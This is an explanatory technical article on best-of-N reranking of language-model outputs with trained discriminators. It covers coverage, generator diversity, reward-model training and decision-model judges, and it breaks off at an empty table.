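# Steering language model text by ranking samples with a trained discriminator, and where the method falls short

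## How a generator and a discriminator work together

Best-of-N sampling controls a language model's output without altering the model. The language model writes N texts for one prompt, a second model scores each text for a desired property, and a program returns the text with the highest score. The property can be a cheerful tone, a topic, freedom from insults, or a correct answer to an arithmetic problem. The method is also called reranking or sample-and-rank. Because it needs only finished samples, it can be used even on a commercial model whose parameters and probabilities the customer cannot see, as Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*.

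### A pool of texts and one winner

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it gives a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text x:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because the draws are random, a second run on the same prompt usually gives a different text. Before turning the model's raw scores for each token into probabilities, the program divides them by a setting called the temperature, T. Likely tokens come up even more often when T is below 1, and rare ones come up more often when T is above 1.

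The generator is the language model that writes the texts. It produces N texts for each prompt, which form the candidate pool. The attribute, written a, is the property the text should have. The discriminator is a trained model that scores a finished text for the attribute. It may be a classifier, which gives the probability that a text belongs to a class such as "positive", a verifier, which estimates whether an answer is correct, or a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a text.

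Take the prompt "I tried the new noodle bar on Friday and", and let the attribute be positive sentiment. Four runs of a generator, with invented scores from a sentiment classifier, might look like this:

| Continuation | Score |
|---|---|
| the queue went round the block, so we ended up at the pub. | 0.22 |
| the broth was so good that I went back on Saturday. | 0.97 |
| it was fine, I suppose, if you like your noodles lukewarm. | 0.31 |
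| my sister had the pork and I had the tofu. | 0.55 |

The program returns the sentence about the broth. The generator is unchanged, and nobody has edited the text. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all four would give the same result. The program also always returns one of the samples, even if they are all bad. Without the broth sentence, it would have returned the one about pork and tofu, which isn't positive at all.

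Whether the pool holds anything worth picking depends on the base rate p, the share of the generator's unselected samples that have the attribute. A pool of N independent samples misses the attribute altogether with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that it contains at least one hit is the coverage:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a quarter of the generator's noodle-bar sentences are positive, four samples give a coverage of 68% and ten give 94%. This is a ceiling, since the discriminator still has to put a hit on top. (The word has another meaning in some of the theory. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use "coverage" for the share of a target model's texts that are at least M times as probable under the target as under the generator.)

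### The goal as Bayes' rule

What one would really like is a sample from p(x | a), the distribution of texts that have the attribute. The generator only offers p(x), which takes no account of a. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, a work on controlling topic and sentiment, connect the two with Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) = p(x) p(a | x) / p(a), or for short p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

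The generator supplies p(x), how likely the text is, and the discriminator supplies p(a | x), how likely the text is to have the attribute. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We can leave out p(a) when comparing candidates because it is the same for all of them, but it still matters because it is the base rate, the chance that a random sample has the attribute.

Best-of-N only approximates this formula. Suppose the generator writes a certain bland compliment ten times as often as a certain rave, and the classifier gives the compliment 0.6 and the rave 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the compliment should still appear about 6.7 times as often (10 × 0.6 / 0.9). But best-of-N picks the rave over the compliment whenever both are in the pool. The generator's p(x) affects which texts enter the pool but not which one is chosen from it, so p(x) matters less as the pool grows.

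### From translation to best-of-N

The formula is older than neural language models. *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) traces its use in translation to Warren Weaver's suggestion, published in 1955, to treat translation as a noisy channel. This approach treats a German sentence x as a garbled version of an English sentence y and looks for the most probable y given x, using p(y | x) ∝ p(y) p(x | y). Researchers revived the idea in the 1990s, and it dominated machine translation for decades.

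Yee, Ng and colleagues used this method with neural networks to rank candidate translations in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). An ordinary translation model first produced a list of candidates by beam search, which extends several partial sentences side by side and keeps the most probable. Two more models then helped rescore the list. One translated backwards to give p(x | y), the probability of the German source x given the English translation y, and the other judged the English alone to give p(y). On German–English news with lists of 100 candidates, the translation model alone scored 39.2 BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, and rescoring with both extra models raised this to 43.2. Adding just the backward model gave only 40.5, and adding just the language model gave only 40.7. With lists of five candidates, the full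 combination reached only 40.8. A year later, Facebook used this ranking method for every test translation it entered in a yearly competition, according to *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020).

Dathathri and colleagues describe this work as related to their own, but there is an important difference. A translation model generates candidates from the German sentence, so most of them are at least relevant. In attribute control by ranking, the desired attribute doesn't influence what the generator writes, so the method depends on some of the samples happening to be positive, on topic, or polite.

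Dialogue researchers came to reranking because neural chatbots around 2015 answered almost anything with "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, generated long lists of replies and reranked them partly by the probability of the user's message given the reply. "I don't know" ranks lower under this method because it fits every message and so doesn't make any particular one more likely.

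Google's chatbot Meena used a method called sample-and-rank that had no discriminator. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the one to which the generator itself gave the highest probability. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) uses the term in the same sense. This ranking can remove odd replies, but it can't steer toward an attribute because the score doesn't measure one.

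Later that year, Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020) put a trained ranker in that position in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*. Their generator was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with extra training on stories. The ranker was a second copy of GPT-2, trained partly on crowd workers' choices among ten possible next sentences. Human judges accepted 33.9% of the sentences from plain GPT-2, 39.8% after the story training, and 62% when the ranker chose the sentences. The last figure comes from only 100 choices, but the 22-point gap is too wide for the small sample to explain.

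The ranker was surprisingly weak, agreeing with the crowd worker's own pick 23.3% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. That was enough to be useful because a sentence can be acceptable without being anyone's favourite, but the ranker still missed many chances to pick an acceptable one. With nine real candidates per turn and a base rate of 39.8%, the coverage formula gives 99%. True coverage must have been lower, because some points in a story are hard to continue, which affects all nine candidates. Even so, the ranker seems to have limited the results more than the generator did.

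By then OpenAI was ranking with reward models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained one on people's choices between pairs of summaries, an approach they trace back to methods for ordering search results. Its main purpose was to retrain the generator. As a simple alternative, they also drew N summaries, with N as high as 512, and kept the one that scored highest, a method they called best-of-N. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a system that answers questions using a web browser. People preferred the top-ranked of 64 answers to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time. The paper also calls the method rejection sampling, but in statistics that term means accepting or rejecting each sample by a test, without ranking.

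Best-of-N is the usual term for this method in research from 2025 and 2026. Sriraman and Block describe the method as widely used, as do Schweisthal and colleagues. The scorer is typically a reward model or a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

### Ranking, steering and retraining

Ranking acts on finished texts, while other methods intervene earlier. Token-level steering changes the next-token probabilities during generation. For example, the Plug and Play method of Dathathri and colleagues slightly adjusts the generator's internal state at each step. Retraining permanently changes the generator's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the common version, in which developers adjust the generator until its texts earn a high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

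The same reward model can be the optimization target in retraining, while in best-of-N it only sorts texts that already exist. Retraining takes a lot of compute once, whereas ranking requires generating and scoring N texts for every answer. A developer can also combine the methods, as the storytelling system did by ranking texts from a retrained generator.

### Measuring the result

The obvious measure is attribute accuracy, the share of returned texts that have the attribute. Human raters give the most trustworthy figure. Dathathri and colleagues showed each pair of samples to three annotators and took the majority view. Human rating is slow, so researchers often also report accuracy measured by an external classifier, one that had no part in the selection. The discriminator that picked the texts can't be used for this, because they were chosen for scoring well on it.

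Human annotators and classifiers can give very different figures. In the sentiment test by Dathathri and colleagues, annotators found the wanted sentiment in 19.3% of unselected samples, while the external classifier found it in 52.2%. Much of the gap is probably due to neutral text, which a person can call neither positive nor negative but a two-way classifier must label as one or the other.

Perplexity shows how improbable a text is to a language model. For n tokens it is

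perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The minimum is 1. Researchers compute perplexity on human writing to evaluate the model. Adiwardana and colleagues report 10.2 for their best version of Meena, and found that people also gave better ratings to versions with lower perplexity. Researchers also compute perplexity on generated text, preferably with a different language model, to check fluency, but the check is only rough because dull, repetitive text is also easy to predict.

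Li and colleagues showed that their reranked replies were more varied using Dist-n, the number of distinct n-word sequences divided by the total number of words. "Good soup and good bread and good wine" has eight words, five of them distinct, so its Dist-1 is 5/8, or 0.63. Six of its seven word pairs are distinct, so its Dist-2 is 6/8, or 0.75. In their Twitter test, reranking raised Dist-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. Dist-n falls as the amount of text grows, because words repeat, so a fair comparison needs collections of similar size.

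KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the output from the generator's own distribution. If q(x) is the probability that text x comes out after selection, then

KL(q ‖ p) = the average, over texts drawn from q, of log( q(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence between the selected text's distribution and the generator's original distribution is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and zero means that selection changed nothing. The usual formula for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. Stiennon and colleagues used it to get 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512, so the divergence grows slowly compared with the number of samples.

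Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not the exact value, as earlier papers had assumed. Their counterexample is a generator that can only flip a fair coin, with heads scoring above tails. Selection can at most make heads certain, so the divergence from the fair coin can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N gets. At N = 8 the true divergence is 0.67 nats, while the formula gives 1.2. The formula is close when a pool rarely contains the same text twice, which is a safe assumption for paragraphs but not for one-word answers.

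## Training the generator to supply useful candidates

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. At each position, the training program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters to raise it. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all tokens of the training text. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Dividing L by the number of tokens gives the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means a lower perplexity. Developers first minimize this loss on a huge general collection of text (pretraining) and then often on a smaller set of examples of the task (fine-tuning).

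Cross-entropy training pushes a generator to put as much probability as it can on the answer in the training set. This suits a user who will take a single sample, but not necessarily one who will choose from a pool. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with two problems. Model A always solves the first and never the second, while Model B solves each 10% of the time. With one sample per problem, A scores 50% and B scores 10%. Extra samples don't help A, but they raise B's coverage, the expected share of problems with at least one correct sample. B's coverage passes A's at seven samples (52%) and is nearly 100% at a hundred.

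So the average base rate is a poor guide to how good a pool will be, because that depends on how p varies from prompt to prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting an average p into the coverage formula always overestimates coverage when prompts differ in difficulty. They also reanalysed a public log in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times. About 27% of single answers were correct. With that average, the formula predicts 99.8% coverage after only 20 samples, but actual coverage after 256 samples was 88%.

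### Why Cobbe et al. stopped after two epochs

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues ran into this conflict while building a best-of-N system at OpenAI, which they described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 school maths problems, each needing two to eight steps of arithmetic, and kept 1,000 for testing. For their generators, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters on the other 7,500 problems and their written solutions, using a cross-entropy loss.

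They trained the 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. Its accuracy with one guess at temperature 0 (always taking the likeliest token) rose almost throughout. The share of test problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses at temperature 0.7 peaked within the first few epochs, then fell much more sharply than one-guess accuracy ever did. They attribute this fall to overconfidence from repeatedly seeing the same solutions, which makes the model's guesses cover less and less of the space of possible solutions. They therefore trained the generator for only 2 epochs, but trained the fine-tuned comparison models, which gave one answer per problem, for 20.

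The generator also had to write out its solutions in full. The 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to give only the final answer.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder set, and had it give answers without working. The table shows the share of test problems solved at least once:

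| Epochs | 1 guess | 16 guesses | 256 guesses | About 4,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Choosing among these four versions by one-guess accuracy would select the worst one for ranking. The model gave its top answer more probability with each epoch, and by the end only a small fraction of its highly confident answers were right. The easiest training problems did the most harm, and further training on them was already reducing coverage on the test set near the end of the first epoch.

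To address this, Chen and colleagues train on coverage itself. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, the loss for that problem becomes −log(1 − (1 − p)^N). With N = 256 and p = 0.05, coverage is already above 99.999%, so the loss is almost zero and training barely raises p further. Under cross-entropy, the loss for the same problem would still be 3.0. The new loss improved coverage on MATH and on a set of theorems to prove, but it assumes a checker that recognises every correct answer, which few attributes have.

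### A verifier trained on the generator's own samples

To train their verifier, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from the two-epoch generator, 750,000 in all. They labelled a solution correct if its final number was right. Some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so a few of the "correct" labels are wrong.

The verifier is a language model with a small addition that outputs a probability of correctness after every token. It started as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3. Training ran for one epoch and minimised the sum of two losses: the squared error between the predicted probability and the label, and the ordinary cross-entropy on the human-written solutions. There were 100 sampled solutions for every human-written one, so the human-written ones were repeated 100 times to keep the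 mix even.

At test time, they used best-of-N with 100 solutions per problem. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 candidates, but 100 gave most of the gain. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. OpenAI reported in its summary that the system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. On small training sets, however, ranking was no better than plain fine-tuning, probably because the verifier memorised final answers instead of learning to recognise sound reasoning.

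They also varied the design in three ways. First, they compared the verifier, which gives a score after each token, with one that scores only the finished solution. The token-level version learned more slowly but ended up better, while the solution-level version soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that judging a solution throughout makes it harder for the verifier to rely on memorised answers. But when they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the solution-level verifier did about as well. So token-level scoring seems to have helped mainly by preventing overfitting, and other ways of preventing it may work just as well.

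Removing the language-modelling loss made the verifier worse. This makes sense, since learning how solutions are usually written helps a model tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

They also paired models of different sizes and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Even a verifier much smaller than its generator was useful, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues. The advantage of a large generator also fits the coverage formula, because no verifier can select a correct solution that isn't in the pool. In the storytelling system of Nichols and colleagues, by contrast, acceptable sentences were common and the ranker was the weak point.

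These comparisons date from 2021 and used a single set of problems. An open model with 7 billion parameters now solves 93% of similar problems from the same collection on the first attempt, so the comparisons are better evidence of how the parts of the method interact than of what sizes to choose today.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

After training, a developer can still change the pool through the sampling settings. Besides temperature, the common ones are top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen figure, such as 0.9 (this p has nothing to do with the base rate). Both cut-offs then rescale what is left so that it adds up to 1. Here is what all three settings do to some invented probabilities for the word after "the broth was":

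| Next word | Unchanged | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| hot | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| thin | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.11 |
| purple | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The best sampling temperature for a pool of candidates differs from the best one for a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues found by trial that 0 worked best for one guess and 0.7 for a hundred. A bad sample does the most harm when it is the only one, but in a pool of a hundred it wastes one place, provided that the discriminator ranks it low. A verifier will usually rank a botched calculation low, but a sentiment classifier may well give "the broth was purple and wonderful" a top score, so high temperatures are riskier with a sentiment classifier.

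No sampling setting adds variety without also letting in more invalid text. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the next-token distributions of current models. For each possible next token, they let the model finish the text and had another model judge whether the result was valid. Usually a few valid tokens held most of the probability, followed by a long tail that mixed valid and invalid tokens. A cut-off that removes the invalid tokens therefore also removes many valid ones, and a higher temperature moves probability to both. Larger models had this problem only slightly less.

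The losses also compound as a text gets longer. If a cut-off excludes a tenth of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the valid texts can still appear. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens.

### How many different texts a pool holds

A pool of 256 texts may contain far fewer than 256 different ones. Bay and Yearick measure this with the effective number of answers, 1/Σ p(a)², where p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a. Two equally common answers give an effective number of 2. If one answer makes up 90% of the samples and ten others make up 1% each, the effective number is 1.2. In the log of 256 answers per problem, the median effective number was about 13.

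The coverage formula should still use 256 rather than 13, because each sample is an independent draw. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs, a problem's success rate hardly changed. Each problem's p already accounts for the repetition. If the generator's most common answer is wrong, p is low, and most of the pool will be copies of the same mistake.

Near-duplicates waste the discriminator's work, and they matter more when an attribute comes in degrees. Fifty rewordings of one mildly cheerful sentence will get about the same score, so the best of them is hardly better than the first. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers per problem, grouped them by meaning and kept 25 from different groups. Those 25 still included a correct answer for up to 95% of the problems, compared with 92% when they kept the 25 most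 probable answers.

Open-ended writing has no final answer to count, so researchers compare texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means two texts have the same embedding. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity within a model's 50 responses was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests.

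Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, got nearly the same average similarity, 0.805, from 15 newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But they object that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison. Two responses to the same request share a topic and format, and their similarity is typically about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that a pool consists of duplicates.

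The objection is sound, but the study that raised it still found a lot of repetition when it counted ideas. Asked for a metaphor about time, the 15 models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 responses, so someone ranking the metaphors for originality would still be choosing mostly among river metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

### What tuning does to variety

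Much of this narrowing happens after pretraining. Developers train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's preferences between answers. For the second stage, they use either reinforcement learning against a reward model or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains how preference tuning can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Suppose a model uses "glad" and "happy" equally often, and 60% of raters prefer "happy". The usual model of preferences gives "happy" a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, if fully optimized, multiplies the odds of "happy" by exp(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, even odds become about 58 to 1, so the tuned model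 would write "happy" 98% of the time.

In practice, preference tuning is only part of the story. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers also published the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 texts per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average distance between embeddings. The table gives the changes as percentages of the untuned model's variety:

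| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before preference tuning began. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because its fine-tuning examples came from only two other models. Instruct learned from a wider mix of sources and lost less variety at that stage, but lost more in DPO. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce a model's variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are more varied than the texts they should imitate, and fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

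In ranking, the loss of diversity can cancel out the benefit of a better first guess. On a set of programming problems, Think solved 87.7% at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

This doesn't make the untuned model the best generator. On the school maths problems, it solved 56% at the first attempt, against 93% for Think, although both reached at least 94% with 16 attempts. In story writing, tuning cut the effective number of different stories among 16 samples from 6.9 to about 2.6. But variety is not much use if the stories are bad, and a judge model preferred the tuned versions' stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

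Measures of word variety can miss a loss of diversity in meaning. On the story task, the tuned model, Think, used more varied words than the untuned model but told more similar stories. A measure similar to Dist-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Ways to widen the pool

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that sampling methods alone can't restore the lost variety, but they tested only one change at generation time. They made Think answer without first writing out its reasoning, and this did not bring variety back. They didn't test rewording the prompt or making the generator take account of its earlier samples.

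Rewording the prompt is the easiest option and works through any commercial interface. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative phrasings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the variety of the embeddings. Under the strongest phrasings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The prompts clearly moved responses away from the most common idea, but they may not have brought in new ones.

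Verbalized sampling goes further by asking the model for several responses at once, each with a probability. In tests reported in *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it raised the variety of a 7-billion-parameter model's stories from 30.2 to 42.1 on a 100-point scale, and their quality from 36.1 to 42.3. The coverage formula doesn't apply to these responses because they aren't independent draws. The model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

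The decoding method of Shi and colleagues makes the candidates differ as it generates them. It runs several searches in parallel. The first always takes the likeliest token, and each of the others gets its own direction in embedding space, at right angles to the rest. As the texts grow, the method gives less weight to these directions and more to keeping the texts apart from one another. It drops any continuation whose probability falls too far below the standard set by the first search. With 25 candidates, coverage improved by 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on the task. The drawback is that, unlike best-of-N, the method needs the generator's token probabilities.

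A developer with several generators can also choose a different one for each prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, had 18 open models write 50 answers to each of 1,000 real user requests. They scored each set by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. The best single model, which was one of the smallest at 1 billion parameters, scored 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each request would have given 33.0%, and a small classifier trained to predict that choice from the request got 26.3%. On a different set of requests, that classifier did not significantly outperform the best single model, though a variant of it did. The benefit of mixing models is also limited by how similar their responses are. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses to the same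 request.

Developers who can retrain the generator have more options. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes restoring some layers of a tuned model to their pretrained state, which recovers variety and can be combined with verbalized sampling. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) add a bonus for variety to the reward. When they trained a model to recommend a city to visit, rewarding quality alone led it to name the same city repeatedly. A bonus for the average distance between answers produced mostly two cities, since two groups far apart are enough to make the average large. Only a bonus based on the volume that the answers' embeddings span together produced a wide range of cities.

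Xu and colleagues train the generator on several different correct solutions to each problem and add random noise to its input, so that different noise leads to different solutions. Their model produced a correct answer within 64 samples for 7 of 30 competition maths problems, compared with 3 after ordinary fine-tuning. There was no gain on a similar set from the following year. The share solved rose from 65% to 75% on an easier competition, but by at most 2.4 percentage points on MATH and four sets of programming problems.

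## Training the discriminator, and what its score really measures

The program returns whichever text the discriminator scores highest. That score predicts how people would judge the text. To provide training data, people label texts as toxic or harmless, or say which of two answers they prefer, and training adjusts the discriminator to match their judgments as closely as possible. If the raters consistently misjudge a certain kind of text, the discriminator learns to make the same mistake.

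### From labels to a score

A classifier learns from single texts, each with a label y, which is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The network computes a raw number z for the text, and the logistic function σ turns z into a score s between 0 and 1:

s = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy between label and score:

L = −[ y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s) ]

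If a sentence is labeled 1, a score of 0.97 adds 0.03 to the loss and a score of 0.55 adds 0.60. If it is labeled 0, a score of 0.97 adds 3.5, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

Labels can also be fractions. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a toxicity classifier on online comments, labelling each with the share of raters who had called it toxic. If that share is f, the loss is lowest when s = f. The score therefore estimates how likely a reader is to apply the label, not how strongly the text has the attribute. Welbl and colleagues make this point about Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. A comment that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily nastier. Similarly, ranking by a sentiment classifier favours the most clearly positive sentence,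 which may be a flat "I am very happy" rather than the most enthusiastic one.

Qualities such as helpfulness are hard to mark as simply present or absent, so reward models usually learn from raters' choices between two texts for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each text a reward r and sets the probability that raters prefer A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

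The loss for a pair is then

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where w is the text the raters chose and l the one they rejected. With rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the model predicts a 69% chance that the first text wins. The loss is 0.37 if it did and 1.17 if it didn't. To build such a model, developers typically replace the last layer of a language model with a linear layer that outputs a single number, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*.

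The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two texts for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every text for one prompt wouldn't change the loss, so training doesn't set a common zero point across prompts. An answer that scores 2 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it means that training provides no basis for applying one cut-off to all prompts.

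### Five kinds of discriminator

The discriminator that needs the least computation is a linear layer on the generator's representations, the lists of numbers that the generator already computes for a text. The Plug and Play method uses one. Such a layer adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the generator's internals and can only use what the generator represents. The version by Welbl and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.78 for toxicity. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most toxic texts and raises few false alarms. When Welbl and colleagues rebuilt the layer on a generator trained on data filtered to remove toxic documents, F1 fell to 0.73.

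A separate encoder avoids this dependence, so it works with any generator, though the developer still needs thousands of labelled examples for each attribute. Welbl and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token, and it classified 96.8% of unseen comments correctly. That figure somewhat overstates how well it detects harmful comments, because most comments are harmless and a classifier that never flagged anything would also be right most of the time.

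A language model used as a judge needs no labelled examples. The developer describes the attribute in a prompt and asks for a grade. Much then depends on how the program reads the answer. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, had FLAN-UL2, an open language model, grade 5,000 search results for relevance. It wrote the lowest grade for 4,793 of them, which left the ranking mostly tied. But the model's probabilities for the grades still differed from result to result, so the program can use the expected grade instead:

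score = Σ j × p(j)

where p(j) is the model's probability for grade j. On a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the top ten results are ordered, expected grades scored 0.47 to 0.48 across eight collections. Written grades with random tie-breaking scored only 0.20 to 0.36.

Even fine-grained scores can be close together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) plots a language model's scores for 180 attempts at computer-terminal tasks, all of them tasks that some attempts had solved and others had not. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. Ranking can work with such small differences, but a little noise is then enough to change which sample ranks first.

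Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This helps most when the judge has to work out the right verdict, as with a mathematical proof. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs of answers of which only one was correct. The model chose correctly 65.6% of the time without reasoning and 84.0% with it. With reasoning, each judgement took a median of 117 seconds on a laptop.

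### Decision models

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, which its founder describes in the launch announcement as built for "fast, structured decisions" (Almeida, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, 2026). Jev was the first of the decision models, general-purpose classifiers that take a text, a question and a list of allowed answers. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the output as a probability for each allowed answer. The question may ask for a choice among options, a yes or no, or a grade on an ordered scale. Because the model writes no text, it answers in a fraction of a second.

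Jev's weights are not public, but developers soon built open models that work the same way. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) describes a simple method that adds small trainable components, called adapters, to an open language model and puts a linear layer on its last internal state, with one output per answer. The layer starts with the weights the language model already used to predict the letters A, B, C and so on. The resulting models matched or exceeded Jev. A decision model of this type is thus similar to the linear layer in Plug and Play, but it is built on a much stronger language model and accepts any question. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) expects a special-purpose classifier to do just as well on one narrow attribute, and sees generality as Jev's advantage.

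Much of the early testing was on search, where the model reorders documents for a query. Zhuang and colleagues studied this use, as did *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) and *Can System-1-Style Decision Models Replace Dedicated Rerankers in RAG?* (2026), which screened 12 decision models alongside nine dedicated rerankers. Good results in search may not carry over to ranking samples, because search documents exist before the query, while one generator writes all the candidates for the same prompt and they may differ only in detail.

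*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with 14 language models and two reward models as judges of language model answers. Jev came within about two points of OpenAI's GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and whether a given source supports an answer, at 1/277 of the price. It trailed GPT-6 by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic. When people checked 69 answer pairs from a hard test on which Jev and GPT-6 gave different verdicts, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. Readers can usually see sentiment, topic and toxicity in the text, so a decision model looks better suited to judging these than to judging correctness.

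Subramanian also tested best-of-N selection, on pools of 16 answers to questions with a single right answer. The table compares judges with DReX-Max, one of the strongest of the 14 decision models in that study:

| Discriminator | Picks the right answer of two | Ranks a right answer first of 16 |
|---|---|---|
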